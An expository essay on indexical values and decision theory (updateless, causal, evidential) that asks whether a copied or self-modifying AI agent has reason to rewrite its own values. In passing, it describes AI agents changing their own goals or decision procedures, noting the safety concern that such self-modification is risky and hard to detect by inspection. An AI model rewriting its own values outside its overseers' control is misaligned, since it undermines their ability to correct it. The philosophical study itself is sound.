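# Indexical values in AI agents, and whether an agent should modify itself to drop them

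## What indexical values are, and what it means to be updateless

An agent has indexical values when what it wants depends on which individual it is. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when. An indexical value is a preference that can't be stated without such a word. Non-indexical values are preferences about how the whole world goes, and they are the same whichever individual holds them. The difference matters because an agent with indexical values can come into conflict with exact copies of itself. It may then have a reason to rewrite its values or change how it makes decisions, though whether it should is disputed.

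Take two computer programs, A and B, with the same code and the same memories, running on separate machines. Each has the goal "the reward for me". (To say that a program wants something means only that it picks the actions it expects to score best by some measure.) Suppose there are three ways to divide up some reward:

| Outcome | "Reward for me", scored by A | "Reward for me", scored by B | "Reward for program A", scored by either | "Total reward", scored by either |
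|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 10, B gets 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A gets 0, B gets 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each gets 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A likes the first outcome best and B the second, although their goals are worded identically and they agree on all the facts. If both had the goal "reward for program A", the conflict would disappear because B would work for A's benefit. It would also disappear if both wanted the total reward to be high. If each program's goal included its own name, the conflict would remain, but the two programs would no longer be identical.

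Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes the same point with two nationalists. Both believe in "my country right or wrong", but they want different things because they live in different countries. He contrasts them with an agent that serves a single cause, such as making paperclips or raising shareholder value, and treats its own life and pleasure as secondary. Copies of that agent all serve the same cause, so their goals don't conflict.

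### A world plus a marked individual

The philosophical background is two papers from 1979. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but the new belief "I am making a mess" made him stop and look in his own cart.

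Perry then tries to replace the "I" and fails. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back in. Any other description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store", has the same problem. He solves it by separating the state a believer is in from the thing believed. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check a cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Similarly, programs A and B are in the same state of wanting, but each wants a different thing.

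Some philosophers don't accept that such beliefs form a special category, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) briefly classifies their objections. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still holds that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he meant in 1979. This dispute about belief matters little here, because A and B will work toward conflicting outcomes under any analysis of what they believe.

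Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the idea from belief to desire and formalizes it. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Both like their world exactly as it is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would gain a desire without wanting the world to be any different.

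Lewis describes such attitudes using centred worlds, an idea he adapts from W. V. Quine. A centred world is a possible world together with one designated inhabitant. Lewis says that "very little" happens to decision theory if we assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of plain ones. Expected utility works as before, but over a finer set of possibilities.

An agent with non-indexical values has a utility function U(w), which assigns one number to each complete way w the world could go. An agent with indexical values needs a function U(w, i), which assigns a number to each pair of a world w and an individual i in it. Lewis has an example in which the second argument is needed. An amnesiac lost in a library has worked out that he is either in the stacks at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library at Harvard, where it is up, and that another amnesiac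 is lost in the other building. The world in which both men go down is a good outcome if he is the man at Stanford and a bad one if he is the man at Widener. The world is the same in both cases, so no function U(w) can represent the difference.

Duplicates come into conflict when their *ranking* of worlds changes with i, as it does for A and B. Utility can depend on i without causing this. Suppose U(w, i) equals some V(w) plus a fixed bonus for being a particular individual, as it might for a god who would like to be the one with the manna. The bonus doesn't affect any choice between worlds, so every individual ranks them in the same order.

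### Indexical is not the same as selfish

Selfishness is the standard example of an indexical value, but a value can be just as narrow without being indexical. Suppose a program manages the affairs of one named woman and cares only about her welfare. Its value is not indexical, because a thousand copies of it would all want the same thing. A commenter made this point in the discussion under Wei Dai (2011), *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the computer scientist who first proposed updateless decision theory. An agent that cares about a particular individual other than itself can have an ordinary utility function over worlds.

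The woman's concern for herself works differently. Wei Dai observes that people aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains, so they can't care about themselves by caring about whoever fits that description. A commenter suggested that they do it by pointing, and compared this to a file offset, a number stored on a computer that gives the position of some data on that computer's disk. If the same number is moved to a machine with different files, it refers to different data.

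A designer can build a program with this kind of pointer without writing the word "I". One of the designs Wei Dai lists is an agent whose utility depends on its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which maximises the reward arriving on its input channel. The phrase "its input channel" is the pointer, since it refers to a different channel in each running copy of the design.

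Indexical values need not be selfish either. Armstrong's nationalist may be ready to die for his country, and a parent who wants "my children" to be safe has a fairly unselfish indexical value. The individual i can even be a person at a moment. Lewis, writing in the middle of graduate admissions, looks forward to sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" His earlier selves know the same timetable but are not content, because his contentment depends on where he is in time.

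### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

What an agent does depends on its utility function and also on its decision theory, the rule it uses to get from beliefs and values to an action. Duplicates create a separate problem for decision theory. Suppose A and B are in separate rooms, and each can either keep 1 unit of reward or have 3 units sent to the other. Each gets 3 units if both send and 1 if both keep.

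Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. A's choice has no effect on B's, and whatever B does, A ends up with 1 more unit by keeping, so A keeps. B runs the same code, so it keeps too, and each finishes with 1 unit when it could have had 3.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well things can be expected to go *given that* the agent takes them. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, calls it the most prominent rival to the causal theory in recent debate. A knows that B runs the same code, so A's sending is very strong evidence that B sends too. A can therefore expect 3 units if it sends and 1 if it keeps, so it sends. Armstrong says the theories differ over copies because a causal reasoner ignores the other copies' decisions, which it does not cause, while an evidential reasoner takes them into account.

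Agents of both kinds normally *update*, meaning that they condition on each observation and then act on what they now believe and value. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible observation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from a fixed earlier standpoint, whatever it has since observed. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) reaches this idea by taking the point of view of an AI's code. The code S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output. S returns the same output everywhere in the world that it runs on X. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) puts it this way: "You're all your copies at once." When the two programs have the same input, the choice therefore determines what happens in both rooms, and sending is the better choice.

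Wei Dai's first version chose an output for the particular input received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later form, in which the agent chooses the whole policy before it looks at the input. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f. It finds the mapping f\* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns f\*(X). The utility function here takes a whole history as its argument and has no place for a marked individual i, which is why it is a real question whether an updateless agent can have indexical values at all.

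The updateless agent and the evidential one first differ in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Wei Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, even when it has seen the coin land heads and knows it will get nothing in return. An updating agent that has seen heads refuses, because it regards the tails branch as something that did not happen.

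An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai also describes an AI that predicts each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls and receives a score for accuracy. The best policy, chosen in advance, is to answer with the share of red balls left in the urn. After one red ball comes out, the answer drops from 1/2 to 4/9, as it would for an agent that updates. The two kinds of agent differ in cases like the mugging, where the agent's action after one observation affects what it receives in a branch where it observed something else.

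### Self-modification and reflective consistency

The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents, which both update, refuse to pay when Omega turns up but would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them before the coin lands. So an agent that expects a mugging, and that Omega has not yet examined, has a reason to commit its later self to paying.

Armstrong lists ways an agent can commit itself to a future decision. It can put money in escrow, make a public promise, or have itself tied to the mast like Odysseus. If it has access to its own motives or decision algorithm, it can rewire them directly. This is self-modification, a deliberate change by an agent to its own program, including its values or its way of deciding. Part of the motive is defensive. If an agent's preferences change predictably, outsiders can exploit it by selling it something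 now that it will later trade back at a loss. According to Armstrong, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless the later copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. The second exception complicates the case of indexical values, because a copy's "me" refers to someone new, and an agent about to be copied can foresee this.

An agent is reflectively consistent when, by its own standards, it has no reason to replace its values or its decision theory. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes this as a test that an AI would apply to itself. The AI would use its decision theory to judge that same theory, and would modify itself if the theory fell short. Passing the test doesn't show that an agent's values are good, since an agent that wants only paperclips may pass easily.

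It is also debatable whether failing is irrational. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose functional decision theory is closely related to the updateless one, think that a way of behaving is rational if it is good for the agent that has it, so they recommend taking one box. On Schwarz's view, an agent can have an excellent reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent and still be deciding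 correctly now, so proving that it would want to self-modify does not prove that its present values are a mistake.

Most of this stays hypothetical for humans, because nobody can duplicate a person. Armstrong warns that evolution gave us no useful intuitions about duplication, merging or amnesia, because our ancestors never encountered them. But anyone with a program's files can start a second run from the same saved state. Each run, or instance, then has its own inputs, and "me" refers to a different instance in each. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that theories of rational action have mostly assumed an agent that stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, so those surroundings may contain copies of it, and it can alter its own parts. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should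 act as though it controls both itself and a second robot with the same source code and experiences, and how a self-improving agent could be sure that it won't change its goals for the worse.

The LessWrong wiki adds a safety concern, which is that a system whose present and future choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky. Indexical values make that conflict hard to spot by inspection, because an engineer who compares A's code with B's will find no difference, even though the two will work against each other.

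## How a copied agent comes to disagree with its earlier self

Two selfish copies of an agent have an obvious reason to compete. The agent they were copied from can also have a stake in the dispute, because it may foresee what one copy will do and, by its own values, want that copy to do something else. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's selfishness works.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

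*Where do selfish values come from?* lists three designs. One computes utility from the agent's perceptions alone. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, gives pleasure minus pain as an example. The number of living humans doesn't qualify, because it can change without the agent perceiving anything. A commenter illustrated the difference with two pills. One cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The other lets him die but makes you believe he recovered and occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. An agent that cares only about its perceptions picks the second pill. De Blanc points out that expected utility theory doesn't require such values. An agent has to calculate inside its own mind, but it can score the futures it imagines by any feature they have.

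AIXI, an ideal learner, has this design. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It starts with every program that could turn its actions into observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops a program once that program's output contradicts what AIXI has observed. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs.

Another design gives the agent a fixed utility function over whole worlds, with a detailed description of the agent written into it at the start. A simple version is "reward for program A". This agent behaves selfishly, but its values are non-indexical.

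An agent of the remaining design starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Suppose four people wake up in separate rooms, two red and two blue, and one room of each colour has a 1 on the wall while the other has a 2. Before opening its eyes, an agent of this kind cares about all four people. When it sees red, it cares about two of them, and when it sees the 1, it cares only about itself. The agent doesn't need a description of itself because its observations single it out.

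According to Wei Dai, only the agent with the built-in description is reflectively consistent. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the coin toss they would have wanted to commit to paying. He assumes that the agent with the built-in description is also updateless. It needs the fixed description to keep its goal from shifting when someone copies it, and the updateless procedure to keep it from abandoning a good policy when it learns how a coin landed.

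### The copying choice

When a commenter doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, Wei Dai offered a case he thought was easier to accept. Someone is about to copy an agent that wants pleasure for itself. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Suppose the agent, before the copying, counts both copies as its future self.

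| Outcome | Value to the earlier agent | Value to the chooser | Value to the other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser takes 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The chooser gives 2 units | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The earlier agent wants the chooser to give, but the chooser takes, because it gets 1 unit by taking and nothing by giving. The two agree about the outcome of each option, and their goals have the same wording. In the notation U(w, i), the worlds w are the same and only the individual i has changed.

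The earlier agent can predict this disagreement. If it does nothing, its copies will get 1 unit between them. If it first rewrites its values so that whichever copy chooses will give, they will get 2. It should therefore accept any self-modification that reduces that total by less than 1 unit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the worry that highly intelligent systems may change their goals to something easier to achieve. In the copying choice, the agent instead changes its successors' goals to serve the goal it has now.

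An agent whose values narrow with each observation has the same problem. Before it is copied, the agent cares about both copies, because both will have made every observation it has made so far. The chooser then sees that it has been given the choice. The other copy does not, so the chooser stops caring about that copy.

Changing from causal to evidential decision theory doesn't help. Evidential reasoning led A and B to send each other 3 units because each copy's sending was evidence that it would receive something too. In the copying choice, only one copy decides, so it gets nothing in return for giving.

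People have a similar conflict without any copying, because "now" is also an indexical. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Updateless Decision Theory* mentions exponential discounting as one way to fix this inconsistency. Each day of delay then reduces value by the same proportion, so the person ranks the two payments the same way whenever they consider them. The equivalent for copies would be to give each individual a fixed weight that doesn't depend on who is doing the weighing, so the copies' values wouldn't conflict.

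### Which copies the earlier agent cares about

The copying choice assumes that the agent cares about both successors equally, which a selfish goal doesn't guarantee. For example, a robot's goal might be to raise a number stored in its memory. After the copying there are two such numbers. The goal as written doesn't settle whether the earlier robot wanted to raise one of them or their sum, so the designer has to decide.

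The conflict also does not require the earlier agent to care equally about both copies. Suppose it puts weight p on the copy that chooses and weight q on the other copy. It then values taking at p and giving at 2q, so it wants the chooser to give whenever q is more than half of p. The chooser takes regardless, because it puts all its weight on itself.

Now suppose the agent cares only about the original, meaning the machine it is already running on, and thinks of the duplicate as someone else. If the original chooses, then p = 1 and q = 0. The earlier agent wants the original to take the 1 unit, and it does, so there is no conflict. If the duplicate chooses, then p = 0 and q = 1, and the earlier agent wants the duplicate to give. But the duplicate has inherited a goal worded "pleasure for me", so it takes. The earlier agent loses more than it did with equal concern for both copies, because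 giving would have been worth 2 units to it and taking is worth nothing.

Random assignment can create a conflict for this agent too. Wei Dai had used an earlier version of the case in a comment on *The iless eye*, a LessWrong post about copying and what a person should expect to experience afterwards. The two copies are randomly labeled A and B, and A gets a button. If A presses it, A is tortured, and if A doesn't, B is tortured for longer. Suppose that neither copy can tell whether it is the original. The original is equally likely to be A or B, so it has a 50% chance of the shorter torture if A presses and a 50% chance of the longer one if A doesn't. An agent that cares only about the original therefore also wants A to press, but A won't press if it cares only about itself.

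Wei Dai argued in the comment that A should press, because refusing would violate time consistency, though he expected a human copy would probably refuse. One reply was that thought experiments like this drastically change the agent's values without drawing attention to the change. Humans define much of what they want in terms of "my future experience", and after copying, that phrase no longer refers to a single person. If this is right, A and the earlier agent disagree as two people with different values do, and A has made no error of reasoning. But the earlier agent still has a reason to prevent the change, since it would also resist a stranger who tried to alter its values.

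The commenters disagreed about who counts as a future self. One was certain of waking up as the original and equally certain of waking up as the copy, because both would remember having expected it. Another believed that identity depends on continuity of substance, so the original could never wake up as the copy.

Derek Parfit's fission cases support caring about both successors. In the best known case, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with that person's memories and character. Parfit argued that the person can't be identical to both, since they are two people, but that the person's relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If he was right, an agent facing a symmetrical split has no good reason to care about one successor and ignore the other. But his argument is about a person looking ahead to the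 split. It doesn't obviously give either successor a reason to care about the other, because neither is a continuation of the other. An agent can therefore care about both successors before the split even if they become rivals afterwards, as they do in the copying choice.

Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* also offers a parallel for the agent that cares only about the original. Sider imagines a man named Mitty who fights crime at night and remembers his dull suburban days, but by day doesn't know that his night-time self exists. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Similarly, a duplicate might look back on the original's life as its own, although the original never expected to become the duplicate. We can predict the conflict without settling whether identity can really work this way. It is enough that the original's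 concern doesn't extend to the duplicate and that the duplicate still calls itself "me".

### Counterfactual mugging and the effect of updating

Counterfactual mugging also makes an agent disagree with its earlier self, but it involves no copying. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The version described earlier swaps heads and tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs it $100 and gains it nothing. If the agent had known about the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it refused to pay Omega. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain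 the game only after the toss.

The discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?* uses a simplified AIXI to show the mechanism. This agent considers only two environments, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, and gives each a probability of ½. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it assigns the heads environment a probability of zero, so it refuses to pay. It is less clear what the full AIXI would do. One commenter argued that many different programs could produce the observation of tails, and that those that model the problem properly might imply paying. Another noted that AIXI can't locate itself in the world at all, because every program it considers is computable and AIXI is not.

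An unselfish agent can come to disagree with its earlier self in the same way. Suppose an agent spends all its money on vaccines at $1 a dose and doesn't care who receives them or who pays. Before the toss, a policy of paying yields 4,950 extra doses on average. After tails, paying means 100 fewer doses and nothing in return, so an updating agent refuses, even though its values are non-indexical and haven't changed. A thousand copies of this agent would all want to refuse after seeing tails, and would all disagree with the same earlier self.

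This result requires that the heads outcome never happens anywhere. Some physicists think that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a different branch of reality. If they were right and Omega tossed a quantum coin, there would be real people in the heads branch who needed vaccines. An agent that cared about people in both branches could then have a reason to pay even after seeing tails, since the people in the heads branch would get 10,000 doses if it paid. An agent that wanted money for "me, here" would still refuse, this time because of its indexical values. Nesov guards against this by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches. A commenter on Wei Dai's post used the quadrillionth digit of pi for the same purpose, since it is the same in every branch.

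The earlier self's preference also depends on what it expects to meet. Commenters on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally reliable being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If No-mega and Omega are equally likely, the earlier self also wants to refuse, so it agrees with the later self.

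Some philosophers don't think a conflict caused by updating is a defect. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, the idea that a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than several people are. A person's earlier and later selves mostly share values but have different evidence, and DiGiovanni denies that any of them has a privileged point of view. This describes the vaccine buyer well, but it fits the copying choice less well, because there the earlier agent and the chooser want different things even when they agree on all the evidence about the options.

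### Separating the two causes

Expected utility is the sum of P(w) × U(w, i) over the possible worlds. In the mugging, seeing tails changes P but not U. In the copying choice, P(w) can stay the same while i changes from the earlier agent to one of its successors. An agent can have either problem without the other. For example, an agent that wants the highest total pleasure will give 2 units to the other copy both before and after the copying, but if it updates on seeing tails, it will still refuse to pay Omega.

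In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) describes another way an agent's actions can differ from its plans. He expects a plan to fail when the agent's preferences at different times are not aligned, as in the copying choice. He is more puzzled by cases where the agent's preferences about the world stay fixed. In one of these, an agent takes one box or two, then bets on whether a predictor correctly predicted that choice. The transparent box is empty, and the other contains $100 only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. A bet that the prediction was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

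A causal reasoner that could settle both choices together would never plan to bet on accuracy, because every plan that includes this bet has an alternative that pays more whatever the predictor expected. But when it has to bet, the agent is almost sure that the prediction was accurate, so it bets on accuracy, even though its desires haven't changed and it has received no relevant news. Schwarz doesn't consider this a flaw in causal decision theory, because an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like those of someone else. The mismatch arises because causal decision theory evaluates acts one at a time, so replacing the agent's indexical values would not remove it.

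The table below omits Schwarz's case. It assumes that the agent cares about both successors before the copying, that the mugger's coin is deterministic, and that the agent had no reason to expect No-mega. The perception-based agent and the agent with narrowing values belong in the upper left cell, and Wei Dai's agent with a built-in description belongs in the lower right. An agent in the upper left could try to leave that cell by freezing its values (replacing "me" with a fixed description) or by rewinding them to what they were before it learned which individual it is. The upper right cell stays open because it isn't clear what "me" would refer to from a standpoint before the copying.

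| | Updating agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Indexical values** | Copying choice: the chooser is in conflict with its earlier self and with the other copy. Mugging: the agent is in conflict with its earlier self. | Open |
| **Non-indexical values** | Copying choice: no conflict. Mugging: the agent is in conflict with its earlier self, but copies with the same evidence agree. | No conflict in either case |

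## The case for keeping indexical values

In the copying choice, a chooser that takes 1 unit for itself acts against the wishes of its predecessor, which wanted it to give 2 units to the other copy. That is a mistake only if the chooser has some reason to do what its predecessor wanted, and it isn't obvious that it has one.

### An agent that never committed itself

Wei Dai stated the chooser's defence while discussing Bomb, a thought experiment by William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, while Left is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A nearly infallible predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take Right, and would have left the box empty if it had expected Left. An updateless agent takes Left even when it sees the bomb, because agents with that policy pay nothing and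 almost never find a bomb.

Suppose the predictor worked by simulating the agent, and the simulation also saw a bomb. An agent who sees the bomb then can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is indexically selfish, she cares only about whichever of the two she is. Her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, which ends as soon as it chooses, but Left kills her if she is real, so she takes Right.

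A commenter objected that before opening her eyes, this woman would have wanted to commit to taking Left. Wei Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that taking Right was rational given her values. He wasn't sure how to reply unless someone could show that her values were wrong. The commenter accepted that taking Right would be rational for her.

The chooser in the copying choice can make the same defence. It can grant that the earlier agent would have accepted a loss to make it give. But the earlier agent didn't do so, and the chooser now does better for itself by taking.

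The best objection is that these agents would have given up something in advance to choose differently. An agent whose copies give without any commitment gets 2 units every time and doesn't have to use resources to bind them. It seems odd to call a way of choosing rational if the agents who use it would give up something to be rid of it.

### Parfit on self-defeating theories

Parfit answers a general form of this objection in the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He discusses the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim that her own life go as well as possible. He calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well.

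One of his examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would only do that if she cared less about her books. She would then find her work boring, which would be worse for her than the exhaustion. So it is in Kate's interest to have this desire, even though it sometimes makes her act against her interest.

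Parfit denies that this refutes the self-interest theory. The theory gives Kate an aim and implies that she should have whatever dispositions best achieve it. If a disposition to always pursue her own interest isn't one of them, the theory supports her having different ones.

Parfit also thinks an act can be irrational even if it was rational to become disposed to do it. In a case he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Under its influence, he tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. Parfit regards this behaviour as irrational, even though it was rational to take the drug.

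The same reasoning applies to the copied agent. If it counts both successors' pleasure and passes on the goal "pleasure for me" unchanged, it gets 1 unit when it could have had 2, so the goal is indirectly self-defeating for this agent. The agent should therefore modify itself if it can, but it doesn't follow that the chooser should give. In one respect the chooser has a better defence than Kate, because when Kate overworks she acts against an aim she still has, while the chooser achieves its own aim as fully as it can by taking.

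The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Parfit's separation of acts from dispositions. He argued that if adopting a disposition is rational, acting on it can be rational too, even when the act itself leaves the agent worse off. But the chooser never acquired a disposition to give, so criticising it requires the stronger claim that an agent should act on commitments it *would* have made, even if it never made them.

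### Meacham on binding

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a rule of just this kind. He arrives at it by criticising an excuse that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer for agents that can't commit themselves.

In Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's main case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, and with it 10 units. Taking any single piece can't change whether the total is finite or infinite, so she does better by taking it, whatever she does about the others. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.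 If she could bind herself, she would commit to some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve does badly because she lacks this ability, not because her decision theory is at fault.

Under what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The loss would therefore not count against the chooser's way of deciding, since an earlier agent able to bind its successors would have avoided it.

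He rejects the principle because the power to bind oneself adds new options, which makes it a different decision problem. A theory that does well in the new problem may still do badly in the old one. He compares this excuse for a theory's bad results to one that causal decision theorists have used in Death in Damascus, where a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo and Death has very probably predicted which. Whichever city the man settles on, he has reason to think he would live longer in the other. A coin whose result Death couldn't foresee would remove this instability and give the man an even chance of surviving, but he doesn't have one. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad results because they arise only for agents who aren't omniscient.

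Meacham accepts a weaker principle, which is that a theory isn't to blame for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories can avoid these results. In what he calls committal decision theory, an agent performs the act it would have bound itself to if it had been able. It scores each comprehensive strategy CS, a complete rule for acting in every decision problem, by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

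where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic gives the agent's initial degrees of belief and iu its initial utilities. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. This takes no willpower and no earlier act of commitment.

If Meacham is right, "I never committed myself" is a weaker defence than it looked, because an agent can follow such a rule without having committed to it. An argument from precommitment is then some evidence against a decision theory, but doesn't refute it. Meacham grants that his own rule has odd results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to her local bar for the atmosphere, even if she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

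His argument is much less damaging to indexical *values*. When he asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself, he sets aside agents who expect their utilities to change. In one of his examples, an agent values the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She would do better by her present values if she followed a different rule later, but this doesn't show that her decision theory is bad. The copied agent is in a similar position because it expects its successor to rank the outcomes differently.

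Meacham also gives a second version of his rule, which uses the agent's *current* utilities and its best estimate of its initial beliefs. Both versions require the vaccine buyer in counterfactual mugging, whose values stay the same throughout, to pay. They differ on the copying choice. If the initial utilities are those of the earlier agent, giving scores 2 and taking scores 1, so the chooser should give. With the chooser's current utilities, giving scores 0 and taking scores 1, so it should take. An agent could therefore accept Meacham's case against the Binding Principle and still keep its indexical values. To prefer the first version, it would need a further reason to treat its predecessor's values as authoritative.

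### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that no earlier standpoint has this authority. It defends evidential agents that also treat facts about their own location as evidence. One rule for doing so is the self-indication assumption, which favours a possible world in proportion to how many observers in it have the agent's evidence.

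The standard case is Sleeping Beauty. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and she can't tell the two days apart. Under the self-indication assumption, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 whenever she wakes. The philosopher R. A. Briggs designed a pair of bets to exploit this. With the adjustable part of the stakes set at $1, they pay as follows:

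| | Heads (one awakening) | Tails (two awakenings) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet at each awakening | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, she reasons that she will make the same choice on any other awakening, so she values the second bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67. She accepts both bets and loses $2 however the coin landed.

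DiGiovanni replies that it depends on which options she has. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and will bind herself to take only the first. If she can't, the first bet is in the past when she wakes, and her beliefs favour the second. Taking both bets is a bad policy, but by then she is choosing only whether to take the second. He treats counterfactual mugging the same way. An agent that can commit in advance should pay, and an agent "born into" the problem should refuse, because the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

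He also describes a case in which an agent with indexical values does worse by not updating. Ten people sit in cubicles while God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and on tails to all ten. Each person in red may then take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who doesn't treat her jacket as evidence still gives heads a probability of ½, so she expects to gain $2 for herself and accepts. But before the toss, each person has a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a ½ chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting costs her 25 cents on average. Someone who updates on her jacket gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses. Updating on its location can therefore lead a selfish agent to make the choice it would have wanted before the toss.

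One critic in the discussion under the post thought that Beauty counts the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and again in her stakes, when either adjustment alone would be enough. DiGiovanni answered that one adjustment concerns what to believe and the other what to do, and that he wasn't aiming for the best result as judged from Sunday. The criticism may be right about Beauty, but it doesn't apply to the agent in the copying choice, which knows where it is and counts nothing twice.

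Wei Dai replied with the case of someone who resolves that, if he ever becomes convinced of updatelessness, he will adopt it from the standpoint of his present beliefs. Once convinced, he might reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. He could then treat his failure to do so as a historical accident and correct it by acting as if he had. Wei Dai saw nothing to stop him from repeating this reasoning for even earlier times. DiGiovanni answered that the lack of an earlier resolution is a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor, and "that's just not my perspective". Wei Dai also asked why, if updating is correct, so few agents would still be doing it in the long run. DiGiovanni gave a similar answer, that the agents that had stopped were bound by their predecessors, whereas he was not.

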